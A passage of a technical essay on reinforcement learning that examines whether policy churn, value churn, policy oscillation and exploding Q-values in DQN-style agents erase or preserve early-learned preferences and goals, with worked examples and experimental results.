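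The trained pair in the example may already have reached the average of its targets, while individual targets are still sometimes 1 higher and sometimes 1 lower. An error of +1 then changes the two values to 10.02 and 10.03, and a later error of −1 changes them back to 10.00 and 9.98. The greedy action switches twice, although the agent has learned nothing. Such noise would account for the churn that remained in Pong after DoubleDQN had stopped improving. It also fits the evidence that the same states keep switching while others don't, since the noise can change the greedy action only in states where the gap between values is small.

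The hypothesis is less precise about how much each kind of noise contributes. R2D2 averages each update over 80 times as many transitions as DoubleDQN, which ought to make its updates much less noisy, but its churn rate is only about a third lower. This may be partly because the transitions come in 32 sequences of 80 consecutive steps, and neighboring steps resemble each other. R2D2 also uses the Adam optimizer, which rescales steps so that smaller gradients do not produce proportionally smaller weight changes. The two agents differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot establish how much each kind of noise contributes.

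Schaul and colleagues also considered an older explanation, policy oscillation. An approximator too coarse to represent the correct values can cycle through the same policies forever, because the best fit to one policy's values makes another policy greedy. They think this is unlikely to be the main cause, since their networks should be able to represent the values reasonably well and networks with more layers churned more. They also constructed a case in which the greedy action in one state alternates at every step of an exact calculation, without noise or a network. Frequent policy change therefore doesn't strictly require their two ingredients, although these are the best available explanation for its scale in Atari agents.

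### The chain effect

Tang and Berseth extended this account from single updates to sequences of updates. To separate churn from intended change, they imagine a virtual network in which an update changes the outputs only for the states it trained on. Value churn is the difference between this network's Q-values and the real network's. They reserve "policy churn" for agents with a separate policy network and call the resulting change in DQN's greedy actions "greedy action deviation".

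Their main theoretical claim is that churn feeds back into learning. An update causes churn in the values and the policy, this churn distorts the quantities the agent uses to compute its next update, and that update causes more churn. They call this the chain effect.

In a value-based agent, one update can lead to further changes in two main ways. The first is through the value estimate itself. Suppose an unrelated update has pushed an accurate Q-value up by 0.05. The next time the agent trains on that state-action pair, the error will be −0.05 instead of 0, and the correction will also change estimates in other states.

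The second route goes through the training target. Suppose a DoubleDQN agent trains on a zero-reward transition into the state from the example. Before the greedy action changed, the target was 0.99 × 10.00 = 9.90. Now the online network selects the second action, whose value in the target network is still 9.98, so the target drops to 9.88. The changed Q-values themselves enter the target only when the target network is next refreshed.

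Tang and Berseth argue that these biases accumulate and can amplify each other. The derivation shows that the feedback exists, but not that it grows, and they leave a theoretical analysis under concrete assumptions to future work. The first route is partly stabilizing, because the new error pulls the estimate back to where it was. Tang and Berseth found that Q-values drifted further from earlier versions of the network as the number of intervening updates increased, but a series of independent random changes would also produce such drift. Churn remained at a similar level when Schaul and colleagues replaced bootstrapped targets with fixed returns, so feedback through the targets cannot be necessary to sustain it.

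### Training against churn

Their remedy, CHAIN (Churn Approximated Reduction), is the second-batch penalty from the MinAtar experiments above. It compares the current Q-values on that batch with those of the network one update earlier. The full loss is

loss = usual Q-learning loss + λ × average of (current Q-value − previous Q-value)²

The coefficient λ determines the strength of the penalty. Tang and Berseth set it to 50 for Breakout and 100 for the other games. It has to be large because the squared changes are small. For example, a Q-value that moved by 0.05 adds only 0.0025 to the sum before averaging. An automatic version adjusts λ to keep the penalty at about 5% of the usual loss.

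CHAIN penalizes the changes caused by the last update as a substitute for those the next update will cause, which are not yet known. The penalty's gradient therefore points back along the previous step, most strongly in the directions that moved many Q-values. This slows helpful and unhelpful changes alike.

Tang and Berseth added CHAIN to DoubleDQN, left the network and other settings unchanged, and ran six random seeds per game. In Breakout, CHAIN stabilized the greedy actions and reduced value churn. The gains in score were especially clear in Asterix and Seaquest. Setting CHAIN's coefficient automatically worked as well as or better than choosing it by hand.

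This is good evidence that value churn causes much of the change in greedy actions. For DQN that is almost true by definition, since the greedy action depends only on the Q-values. The experiment is weaker evidence that churn had been hurting the agents' performance, because limiting changes to the weights might improve scores simply because the original steps were too large.

Tang and Berseth checked this possibility by varying the step size and the refresh rate of the target network. These are DoubleDQN's average final scores without CHAIN, over six seeds:

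| Setting | Asterix | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.05 | 49.21 |
| Step size halved | 19.26 | 55.83 |
| Step size divided by 10 | 16.20 | 49.20 |
| Target network refreshed a fifth as often | 11.36 | 50.76 |
| Target network refreshed five times as often | 18.26 | 54.33 |

They conclude that slower learning cannot solve churn. That fits their results for TD3, an agent with a separate policy network, whose score on a simulated walking task fell from 4,059 to 2,775 when they halved the step size. But halving it improved DoubleDQN in both games, so some of CHAIN's benefit for DoubleDQN may come from correcting a step size that was too large. Comparing CHAIN with a DoubleDQN agent that has a well-tuned step size would help settle this.

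The intervention also does not test the chain effect directly, because it suppresses churn at every update. Researchers could test whether churn compounds by suppressing it for a single update and measuring whether the difference grows or fades over the following ones. The results do not show that all churn is harmful, either. Tang and Berseth found that in TD3 and another agent with a policy network, changes to actions outside the batch tended to raise the agents' own estimates of those actions' value. They list the good and bad effects of churn on generalization as an open problem.

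A newer experiment gives more direct evidence that unsettled values can damage a policy. In *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), a PPO agent in a grid of four connected rooms began changing its policy while its value estimates were still badly wrong. The estimates churned, and around the 80th iteration the agent forgot much of what it had learned. It had come to avoid the regions where it could have collected the data to correct its estimates, so in this case value churn contributed to a data trap instead of preventing one. A second agent waited for its estimates to settle before each policy change, kept visiting those regions, and reached the optimal policy.

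## Whether changing actions means changing behavior

Premise 2 is that an agent whose greedy actions keep changing has not retained its early behavior. But a churn rate measures only how many greedy actions an update changes. Some of those changes make no difference to an episode, and later updates may undo others.

### Changes without consequences

In many video games, a character cannot steer while falling. If the agent's greedy action changes from "left" to "right" during the fall, this counts as churn, but the character still lands in the same place.

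Schaul and colleagues describe such cases using a policy's null space, the set of all policies that have the same value as it in every state. A policy's value in a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect by following the policy from there. The diameter of the null space is the largest policy change between any two of its members.

Suppose an agent moves one square at a time on a four-by-four grid and is rewarded for reaching the top right corner. In the nine squares outside the goal's row and column, going up and going right are equally good. Each of the other six squares has only one best move. An optimal agent can therefore change its greedy action in 9 of 15 squares, or 60%, and still reach the corner from anywhere in the fewest steps. The correct action gap in those nine squares is zero, so even a tiny estimation error determines which action is greedy.

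Schaul and colleagues use this idea to explain why DoubleDQN can keep playing Pong at its best level while each update changes the greedy action in 5% of states. When the ball is at the far end of the screen, the agent can move its paddle the wrong way for a moment and still get back in time. If many states are like this, the null space around the best policy is large, and the policy can keep changing within it without losing points.

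They tested the idea more directly in the toy paddle game Catch, where they could calculate the correct Q-values. They trained DQN-like agents with 1,000 random seeds and separated the states with a correct action gap of zero from the rest. Well after the agents had learned to play perfectly, the remaining churn was concentrated in the zero-gap states, for example when the ball was still high up. In states where the choice of action mattered, changes became increasingly rare.

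In Catch, when the paddle is against a wall and the ball is directly above it, pushing into the wall has the same effect as standing still. Churn in these states rose from relatively low early in training to relatively high well after convergence. Schaul and colleagues presume that the agent first had to learn that the two actions are equivalent. If so, the extra churn came from better value estimates, not from forgetting.

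The earlier tests with duplicate actions do not rule out the null-space explanation. Most swaps were between actions not known to be equivalent. But in a state where every action is harmless, the agent can swap any action for any other without harm. When R2D2 had 54 actions, a random swap would have picked a copy of the previous action only 2 times in 53.

Individual actions also matter little in some tasks outside Atari. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021), Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger took ten trained policies for a simulated walking robot and replaced a growing share of their actions with random ones, and the reward declined gradually.

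Agents that learn from stored sequences of several steps provide indirect evidence. Such a sequence reflects the agent's current policy only up to the first action that this policy would not have taken. If the current policy disagrees with the older one in 40% of states, the first such action comes after two or three steps on average. Yet agents can learn surprisingly well from whole sequences without correcting for this mismatch. Schaul and colleagues suggest that successive policies are roughly in each other's null spaces, so the disagreements seldom affect the reward. That is plausible, but agents could also learn well simply because the benefit of learning from distant rewards outweighs the error.

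Null spaces explain how an agent can churn and still play well, but some policy changes do harm performance, so no particular change can be assumed harmless. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a widely used agent with a separate policy network on standard control tasks. Its performance rose and fell during training, and the policies that researchers usually report, such as the last one of a run, could be considerably worse than the best one found along the way. In the forked setup, where a frozen copy of the agent gathers all the data, the learning copy can become unstable and collapse even when it starts from a strong policy.

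### Change per update and net change

Even consequential changes in action may not accumulate. Suppose an agent has two actions in a state, and its greedy action there changes in 10% of updates. At least two very different processes could produce this rate.

In a returning process, the agent has a favorite action. If the favorite is greedy, an update displaces it with probability 1/18, and if it is not, an update restores it with probability 1/2. The favorite is therefore greedy 90% of the time in the long run. The agent switches away from it in 0.9 × 1/18 = 5% of updates and back to it in 0.1 × 1/2 = 5%, so total churn is 10%.

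In a drifting process, there is no favorite. Each update changes the greedy action with probability 0.1, whichever action is greedy at the time.

The difference between the two processes appears when we compare checkpoints (saved copies of the agent) that are further apart. After k updates, the probability that the greedy action differs is 0.18 × (1 − (4/9)ᵏ) for the returning process and 0.5 × (1 − 0.8ᵏ) for the drifting one.

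| Updates between checkpoints | Disagreement, returning process | Disagreement, drifting process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 14% | 18% |
| 5 | 18% | 34% |
| 10 | 18% | 45% |
| 20 | 18% | 49% |
| 100 | 18% | 50% |

Over 10 million updates, either process would change the greedy action about a million times. But if the favorite in the returning process formed early, the agent still prefers it 90% of the time at the end, while the drifting process loses almost all trace of its early preference within a few dozen updates. Premise 2 is therefore false in general, because an agent can keep changing its greedy action and still retain its early preference. To find out whether a real agent has done so, we need to know how disagreement grows with the number of updates between checkpoints.

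In Tang and Berseth's MinAtar measurements, disagreement climbed to over 20% across 20 updates. These measurements do not show whether the policy keeps returning to its earlier actions or drifts away from them. A returning process with 10% churn would level off at 18% disagreement, which is close to the measured figure, but a drifting process with only 2% churn would reach 28% after 20 updates.

R2D2's plateau of between 20% and 60% in most games looks more like returning than drifting, at least over 100 updates. But a plateau of, say, 40% has several possible explanations:

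- Every state has a favorite action that is greedy about 72% of the time, with one competitor.
- In 80% of states the agent drifts between two actions, and in the rest it never changes.
- In 42% of states the greedy action is effectively random among all 18, and in the rest it never changes.

In the first case early preferences could survive everywhere, and in the second they would survive in only a fifth of states. An average over states cannot separate these cases. Researchers would have to follow individual states and record how often each action is greedy there. R2D2's results in Skiing show how misleading the average can be. In each comparison, the greedy action had changed either in all of the 2,560 sampled states or in none of them. Schaul and colleagues infer that the Q-values hardly depended on the state at all, so the agent had in effect a single preference for the entire game.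 (It also failed to learn the game.)

A plateau over 100 updates can also hide slow drift. Suppose that in the returning process the two actions swap roles once every 10,000 updates on average. Checkpoints 100 updates apart would then disagree about 19% of the time instead of 18%, which would be easy to miss. But over 10 million updates, the favorite would change about a thousand times, and no trace of the early preference would remain.

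The target network is a reason to take this possibility seriously. DoubleDQN in MinAtar refreshes its target network every 1,000 updates, so a comparison over 20 updates covers 2% of that interval. For the Atari agents, 100 updates cover a quarter of the interval in R2D2 and about 1/75 of it in DoubleDQN. Most of these comparisons are therefore between two networks that trained towards targets from the same frozen copy. Each refresh changes the targets in many states at once, and any drift this causes would mainly show up over longer spans. Tang and Berseth saw churn level off within 50 updates in TD3 and SAC, which have separate policy networks, and they suspect that the slowly changing target networks limit it.

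Schaul and colleagues did make one longer comparison in the forked experiments, where they tracked how far the learning copy had moved from the frozen policy it started as. But the starting policy had already trained for 50 million frames, and the learner did not gather its own data, so this comparison cannot show what happens to early preferences in normal training.

The published curves for an agent that gathers its own data stop at 100 updates. Researchers could extend them with little effort by saving checkpoints throughout a run and comparing greedy actions on a fixed set of states at, for example, 1%, 10% and 100% of training. They should report states with sizable action gaps separately, because an agent that switches between two equally good actions has hardly lost a behavior.

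### Whether a different start leads to a different end

Even if such a comparison found that most early greedy actions survive, it would not establish lock-in, which means that the agent would have ended up differently if it had started differently. In the two-room world, an agent that happens to learn "right" early will still go right at the end, but so will every other agent that learns the task properly, because right is the correct action. Testing for lock-in therefore requires more than one run.

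Hussing and colleagues provide some of the best recent evidence on how much final policies can differ. They trained two variants of SAC on 18 simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds per task and 2 million environment steps per run. SAC learns Q-values, but a separate network chooses the actions, with some randomness. For each task, they collected the states that the ten final policies visited in 20 evaluation episodes each. They then compared every pair of policies on these states using a symmetric version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

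If two bell-shaped distributions over a single number have the same spread, a divergence of 1 means that their averages are 1.4 standard deviations apart, and a divergence of 100 means 14. Both SAC variants scored well, but the divergence between their runs was very large. Hussing and colleagues then made each agent act more randomly wherever the estimates of its two value networks differed. This reduced the divergence about a hundredfold and, with a suitable setting, did not lower the scores. Reducing the divergence to around 1 lowered one variant's performance by roughly 5% and the other's by more than 10%.

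A large divergence can overstate the difference in behavior, because narrow distributions count as far apart even if their averages are close. Hussing and colleagues also calculate the divergence before a final step that squeezes each action into the range from −1 to 1. Actions of 3 and 6 are far apart before that step, but the robot's joint receives almost the same command for both, 0.995 or 1.000. However, Hussing and colleagues also measured the distance between the policies' actions over 100 steps, and their method reduced that distance considerably too.

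The differences were also visible. In a task where a simulated two-legged cheetah has to run, one standard agent began with a small hop, another walked, and a third made a medium-sized hop and then a larger jump. With the new method, all three agents started with a wide jump. The same training procedure can evidently produce different ways of moving that all earn a high reward.

None of this shows that early behavior caused the differences, because a random seed affects the whole run. It usually determines the initial weights, as well as the exploratory actions and the choice of training batches until the last update. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* lists several possible sources of disagreement between runs, including statistical noise, local minima, and agents exploring different parts of the environment. Only some of these are related to early behavior.

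Churn adds to the problem in value-based agents, because two runs with the same favorite action in every state would still disagree 18% of the time if both followed the returning process. Researchers should therefore compare the disagreement between runs with that between nearby checkpoints of the same run. Agreement can also be misleading, since PQN agents in the rounding experiments from *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* could agree on the wrong actions in Breakout and score poorly.

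A better test is to start two runs identically and vary the randomness afterwards. Bjorck and colleagues did this with an agent that learns to control simulated robots from images. For each of five tasks, they created ten combinations of initial weights and initial experience, which the agent had collected by acting at random. They started two runs from each combination, with all other randomness independent. The correlation between the paired runs' scores was close to zero, whereas the scores should have been similar if the starting point decided the outcome.

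This is limited evidence against lock-in at the very beginning of training. With only ten pairs, a correlation in a single task has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. Averaging over five tasks helps, but a modest effect could still go unnoticed. The researchers also compared scores rather than actions, and two runs can earn the same score with different gaits. Since the shared experience came from random actions, the runs in a pair did not share any early learned behavior.

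Another of their experiments comes closer to testing runs that share something learned. They took the image-processing layers of a successful run after 500 of its 1,000 episodes and used them to initialize new runs. If these features had determined how training turned out, the new runs' scores should have varied less. But averaged over the five tasks, the standard deviation of the scores fell only from 181 to 174, and in the walking task it rose from 350 to 429. So runs can share features from halfway through training and still end up with very different scores.

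Yet in the same experiments, some early failures clearly lasted. Among 40 runs of the walking task, several had made no progress after 500 episodes, and most of those made none in the next 500 either. Bjorck and colleagues traced the failures to agents that constantly push their joints to the limit. At the limits, the squeezing function is nearly flat, so changing the weights barely changes the action, and the policy network receives almost no learning signal. All the agents seemed to have this problem at first. Most escaped it, but the ones that failed kept choosing extreme actions throughout training.

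This is close to literal action retention, although the measurement covers only the size of the actions, not their direction. Together with the paired runs, it suggests that neither the initial weights nor the first data determine which runs get stuck. Chance events during early training seem to matter more. DQN has no squeezing function on its outputs, so it cannot get stuck in exactly this way.

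Researchers could also use the paired design to measure when an outcome becomes fixed. They could copy an agent after 1%, 5% or 20% of training and continue training each copy with independent randomness. If copies from the 5% mark ended up much more alike than unrelated runs, something in the first 5% of training had a lasting effect. If they ended up no more alike, that early training had no lasting effect, at least on the chosen measure.

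A study of the effect of early training would need many runs from each starting point. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on two different reward objectives, with three seeds each. On one behavioral measure, results for the first objective ranged from −0.070 to +0.110 across seeds, while the averages for the two objectives differed by less than 0.06. If behavior can vary more between seeds than between rewards, one run per starting point will reveal little about that effect.

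### Changing the route and changing the goal

So far, "behavior" has meant actions or scores. Goal retention is about what the agent steers towards, and neither actions nor scores measure that reliably.

On the four-by-four grid, two agents that both head for the top right corner can disagree in 60% of the squares. Two agents with different goals can both go straight up until they reach the top row, where one turns right and the other turns left. They choose the same action in all 12 squares below the top row but end up in opposite corners. High churn is therefore compatible with a constant goal, and changing the action in only a few squares can change the goal.

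Scores do not solve the problem, because agents with different goals can earn the same reward. In the video game from Hubinger's talk, the coin was always at the right-hand edge during training. An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right would take equally good actions in every training level, so their policies belong to the same null space on those levels. If someone moves the coin, the two agents go to different places. Schaul and colleagues sampled states from the replay buffer, so a change from one of these goals to the other might not show up in their measurements.

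Separating goals from routes requires situations in which the candidate goals lead to different outcomes. For example, researchers could put the coin on the left and test checkpoints from throughout training in the same set of modified levels. For each checkpoint, they would record the greedy actions and what the agent reached. They could then plot how often pairs of checkpoints disagree on each against the number of updates between them.

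If the agent kept reaching the same kind of object while disagreement about actions rose quickly, that would be good evidence that the goal outlasted the churn. If the object reached changed as readily as the greedy actions did, the agent would have no stable goal. The test levels should include many layouts and distances, since an agent that always turns left at the first junction might otherwise seem to prefer whatever lies there. Researchers would also have to exclude agents that are too incompetent to reach anything, because their failures wouldn't show that their goals had changed.

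Every successful run might acquire the same stable preference, whatever goal it was first trained on. To show that early training produced the preference, researchers would have to train some agents on one goal and others on another, then give both groups the same further training with a reward that fits either goal equally well. If the groups' preferences still differed afterward, that would be goal retention in the counterfactual sense, even if the agents' greedy actions had changed often during the shared training.

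Brown and Young's maze experiments, in which parts of a first goal survived training on a second, have some of these features. But the agents used PPO, and the researchers did not relate the agents' preferences to churn. The churn experiments on DQN and related algorithms track greedy actions in detail but include no test that would reveal a change of goal.

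## Value instability and the deadly triad

Premise 1 also covers the Q-values themselves, which in some agents grow far beyond any return the agent could collect. This growth has a different cause from churn, and it can preserve an early preference instead of erasing it. Exploding values are therefore not necessarily stronger evidence against lock-in than churn is, even though an agent with such estimates may seem to have lost everything it learned early.

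### Why three components are more dangerous than two

Exploding values are the typical result of combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the deadly triad in their textbook on reinforcement learning. Function approximation computes the values of different states from shared weights. Learning is off-policy when the agent trains on states and actions in different proportions than the policy it is learning about would produce.

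DQN has all three elements of the deadly triad. It is off-policy because it learns about the greedy policy from a replay buffer that also contains random exploratory actions and experience from many older policies.

Together, the components can form a feedback loop. When training raises the value of one state, the shared weights also raise the value of the next state, and bootstrapping puts that higher value into the target for the first state. Removing any one component breaks the loop. If the values are stored in a table, raising one doesn't change the next. Without bootstrapping, the targets are actual returns, which do not rise with the estimates. With on-policy data, the agent also updates the next state as often as its policy visits it, so it soon corrects the unintended rise.

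*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts two early cases. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon succeeded with bootstrapping and function approximation, but it trained on games it played with its current policy. In 1995, Leemon Baird constructed a six-state problem that combines bootstrapping and function approximation with off-policy training, and in it the weights grow without limit.

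The rule that any two components are safe together holds mainly for linear approximators, in which each value is a weighted sum of fixed features. With a nonlinear network, bootstrapping can be unstable even when the data is on-policy, as Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*.

### A two-state example

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy devised a much smaller example, which van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) use in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. In a simple version, the first of two states leads to the second, which leads back to itself. There are no rewards, so the correct value of both states is 0. The agent estimates each state's value by multiplying a single weight w by a fixed feature, which is 1 for the first state and 2 for the second, so its estimates are w and 2w.

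Suppose that w is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, the step size α is 0.1, and the agent updates only the first state. The target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the estimate is 1, so the error is 0.8 and w rises by 0.08. But this also raises the second state's value, from 2 to 2.16. The new target is 1.944 and the new estimate is 1.08, so the error has grown to 0.864. In general,

change in w = α × (γ × 2w − w) = α × (2γ − 1) × w

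If γ is above ½, every update moves w further from zero. Here w grows by 8% per update, or about 2,200-fold in 100 updates. The approximator is strong enough for the problem, since w = 0 gives exactly the right values. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes this point with a similar calculation, in which 99% of the updates go to the first state.

If a table stored each value separately, the second value would stay at 2 and the first would settle at 1.8. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return of 0, and w would shrink by 10% per update.

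Each update of the second state shrinks w by 4%. With one such update for each update of the first state, w still grows by 3.7% per pair, but two are just enough to stop the growth. On-policy learning helps because an agent that follows the transitions enters the second state once and then stays there, so it would make many more than two. With DQN's discount factor of 0.99, however, it takes about two dozen updates of the second state to cancel one update of the first.

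A target network slows the growth of w, but w still grows without limit. If the agent refreshes the target network every 100 updates, w climbs towards 1.8 times its old value and almost reaches it before the next refresh. Without a target network, w would grow 2,200-fold over the same 100 updates.

The example also shows that premise 3, the claim that instability is incompatible with lasting effects of early training, is false as a general rule. Over 100 updates of the first state, w grows from 0.01 to about 22, or from −0.01 to about −22. If we add a third state, which the agent never trains on, with two actions whose features are 1 and 2, the second action is greedy whenever w is positive and the first whenever w is negative. The explosion therefore makes a tiny initial preference permanent, whereas stable on-policy learning drives w to nearly zero from either start. A deep network may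 behave differently, because its many weights need not all grow in proportion.

### Soft divergence in deep Q-networks

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often values explode in practice by training variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They varied the size of the network, how the agent computes its targets, how many rewards it sums before bootstrapping, and how strongly it favors transitions with large errors during replay. They ran each of the 336 resulting settings three times per game, for about 20 million frames per run.

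Rewards were limited to between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no correct Q-value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The researchers called estimates beyond this limit "soft divergence" to distinguish them from estimates that grow without bound.

No run diverged without bound, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which has no target network, and in 33% of runs with a variant called inverse double Q-learning. In that variant, the target network chooses the next action and the online network supplies its value, which reduces overestimation but leaves the feedback loop in place. The two variants in which the target network supplies the value were the most stable.

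The other settings also mattered:

| Change in the setting | Soft divergence, plain Q-learning | Soft divergence, double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps instead of 1 | fell from 94% to 21% | also fell |
| Larger network | rose from 53% to 67% | about 10% at every size |
| Stronger preference for large errors | rose from 52% to 77% | rose from 2% to 23% |

The first and last rows fit the theory. Longer returns mean less bootstrapping, and strongly favoring large errors makes the data more off-policy. The result for network size surprised the researchers, who had expected larger networks to behave more like lookup tables. One possible reason is that they used one step size throughout, and the same step can change a larger network's output more. The larger networks still achieved higher scores.

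In many runs, the estimates quickly rose past a million and then returned to below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the two-state example by adding a second trainable number, u, to both features. As the weight grows, training raises u, which brings the ratio of the two values closer to one. The push from the first state weakens until the pull from the second outweighs it, and both values fall back to zero. A network with millions of weights may recover in a similar way, but the Atari experiments did not test this.

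These results add to the evidence that exploding values are not the main cause of churn. Double Q-learning soft-diverged in only about 10% of runs, but Schaul and colleagues, using different settings, found that DoubleDQN churns even after it has learned to play well.

### Stabilizing methods and remaining failures

Many value-based agents still use target networks. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) explain in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* that refreshing the target network less often makes training more stable but means the agent learns from older information. Their method concentrates training on transitions where the target and online networks' estimates largely agree. It raised the median peak score on a set of ten Atari games by 38%.

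Theory supports target networks only under certain conditions. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) gives an example in which a linear agent diverges despite its target network, and adds a limit on the estimates to prevent this. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) proves that learning converges when the target network is updated infrequently enough, but only if the learning problem meets certain mathematical conditions.

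A more recent approach changes the network so that it needs no target copy. Gallici and colleagues use layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard size for every input. They split instability into a part from the network's nonlinearity and a part from off-policy data. The nonlinear part shrinks towards zero as normalized layers get wider.

The second part is simple when there is one weight. If the trained state has feature b and the next state has feature a, the weight grows when γab − b² is positive. In the two-state example, this expression equals 0.9 × 2 × 1 − 1 = 0.8, the growth rate found above before multiplying by the step size. If normalization keeps a at or below 1, the expression cannot exceed (γ/2)², or about 0.2, whatever data the agent uses. A small penalty on large weights then makes the total negative. The proof assumes that the weights stay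 within a bounded region, which Gallici and colleagues consider a formality.

Normalization and a small penalty together stabilized Baird's problem, and most of the effect came from normalization. In all the other environments tested, normalization alone was enough. The resulting agent, PQN, reached human-level scores in 40 of 57 Atari games. It did worst in games that are hard to explore.

Other researchers have since dropped more of DQN's original machinery:

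- *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that batch normalization, which uses statistics from a whole batch, can also work in PQN. It had a reputation for harming such agents, but the outcome depends on which statistics the agent uses when it acts and computes targets.
- Streaming agents learn from each transition once, as it arrives, without replay, batches or a target network. According to *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026), deep networks often failed in this setting until researchers introduced a more reliable family of methods in 2024. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) reports that four-legged walking and object manipulation remain difficult to learn this way from scratch.
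- CrossQ, an agent for continuous control, uses batch normalization instead of a target network. It became unstable when it made many updates per step of experience, and *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) fixed this by also normalizing the weights.

Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* that the weights of unmodified linear Q-learning approach a bounded set if the agent explores with a suitable softmax policy. The softmax temperature rises in proportion to the size of the weights, so larger Q-values do not make the policy greedier. But the weights may keep moving within that set, so the result does not guarantee a stable policy.

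Some deep agents still fail. In *Reliable Policy Iteration*, Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) trained DQN and Double DQN to balance a pole on a cart. At every network size, both agents' value estimates often exceeded the highest possible return, about 99. With only eight units per layer, both agents learned the task, then lost more than half their peak performance. Agents with larger networks scored better here but still overestimated, so a rising score does not show that the value estimates are accurate.

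The most detailed recent evidence comes from Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*. They trained SAC agents to control a simulated two-legged walker. The value networks were unusually wide, with 2,048 units per layer and no normalization, and were updated four times per step of experience. Of 64 runs that differed only in their random seeds, 31 failed within 80,000 steps because the loss exploded.

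Bu and colleagues measured how fast the Q-values grew between steps 5,000 and 15,000 of a run. When they compared pairs of runs, the one with faster growth failed first in about 78% of cases. At step 15,000, the Q-values in the runs that later failed were typically still less than a hundredth of their size at failure.

This is evidence that early differences can persist through unstable training. It does not show that the early growth caused the failure, because something else in a run, such as its initial weights, could have produced both. To test whether it did, researchers could slow the growth only during the first 15,000 steps and see whether the run still fails.

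Bu and colleagues tested layer normalization throughout training. In 32 matched pairs of runs, it reduced failures from 17 to 0, but in pairs where neither run failed, the normalized agent's final return was only about a third of the other's. Networks of standard width had no failures in a shorter test, even with 16 updates per step. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that normalization made PPO's performance more consistent but not SAC's. Normalization can therefore prevent runaway values without making the agent better or more predictable.

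### Three kinds of instability

Exploding values, churn and policy oscillation can occur separately, although the argument from churn treats instability as a single phenomenon. One way to tell them apart is to picture each setting of the weights as a point in space. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis divide this space into greedy regions, and within each region the greedy action in every state stays the same.

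Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) explain in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* that, for a linear agent, each region is a cone extending outward from zero. Multiplying all weights by the same positive number multiplies all Q-values by that number, so their order stays the same. Values can therefore explode along a cone without changing any greedy action. Something similar may have happened in some of van Hasselt and colleagues' plain Q-learning runs, where agents had values around 1,000 but still played reasonably well. The researchers infer that these agents roughly preserved the ranking of their actions, but the study did not measure churn.

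For a softmax policy with a fixed temperature, exploding values can even strengthen a preference. At a temperature of 1, the agent in the earlier example chose almost evenly between actions valued at 10.00 and 9.98. If both values grow a thousandfold, it almost always chooses the first.

Churn occurs in states where the action gap is small, so a small change in the value estimates can change the greedy action. It can continue even when the values aren't growing and the algorithm doesn't bootstrap.

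In policy oscillation, the learning process drives the weights back and forth between regions because of the approximator's limited capacity, not because of noise. Suppose policy A is greedy when a single weight is positive, and policy B is greedy when it is negative. The weight that best fits the data is −1 under A and +1 under B. If each update moves the weight a tenth of the way to the current best fit, a weight of 0.05 moves to −0.055, then to 0.0505, and so on.

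*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) recounts that Geoffrey Gordon observed such oscillation in 1996 in Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning. Using on-policy data therefore does not prevent it. If the step size shrinks, the weights can settle at a boundary while the policy keeps switching, which *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls chattering. *Ensuring Monotonic Policy Improvement in Entropy-regularized Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that Wagner called policy oscillation "overshooting" and found that it can occur even when the value estimates have converged.

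| | Exploding values | Policy churn | Policy oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | the size of the Q-values | greedy actions in many states | the policy, within a recurring set |
| Main cause | feedback through the targets | noisy updates, shared weights and small action gaps | each policy's fitted values favor another policy |
| Requires bootstrapping | yes, in the standard account | no | no |
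| Greedy actions can stay the same | yes | no | no |

Gopalan and Thoppe show how much these differences matter for lock-in. They ran a linear variant of DQN three times on a problem with two states and two actions. All the runs started from the same weights, under which the greedy policy was already optimal. One run ended with the optimal policy, another settled on a worse one, and the third kept switching between two worse ones. Chance events during training decided the outcome, rather than the starting behavior, and the agent was unlikely to leave some of these outcomes once it reached them. Early chance events could have lasting effects in such a problem, even if the policy never stops oscillating.

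In their second problem, the values were stable and the weights approached the same point from every start, so the starting point had no lasting effect. The greedy policy at that point was the worst of the four possible ones. In the two-state example, the values explode and the outcome depends entirely on the start. An agent's stability is therefore a poor guide to whether its early training matters.

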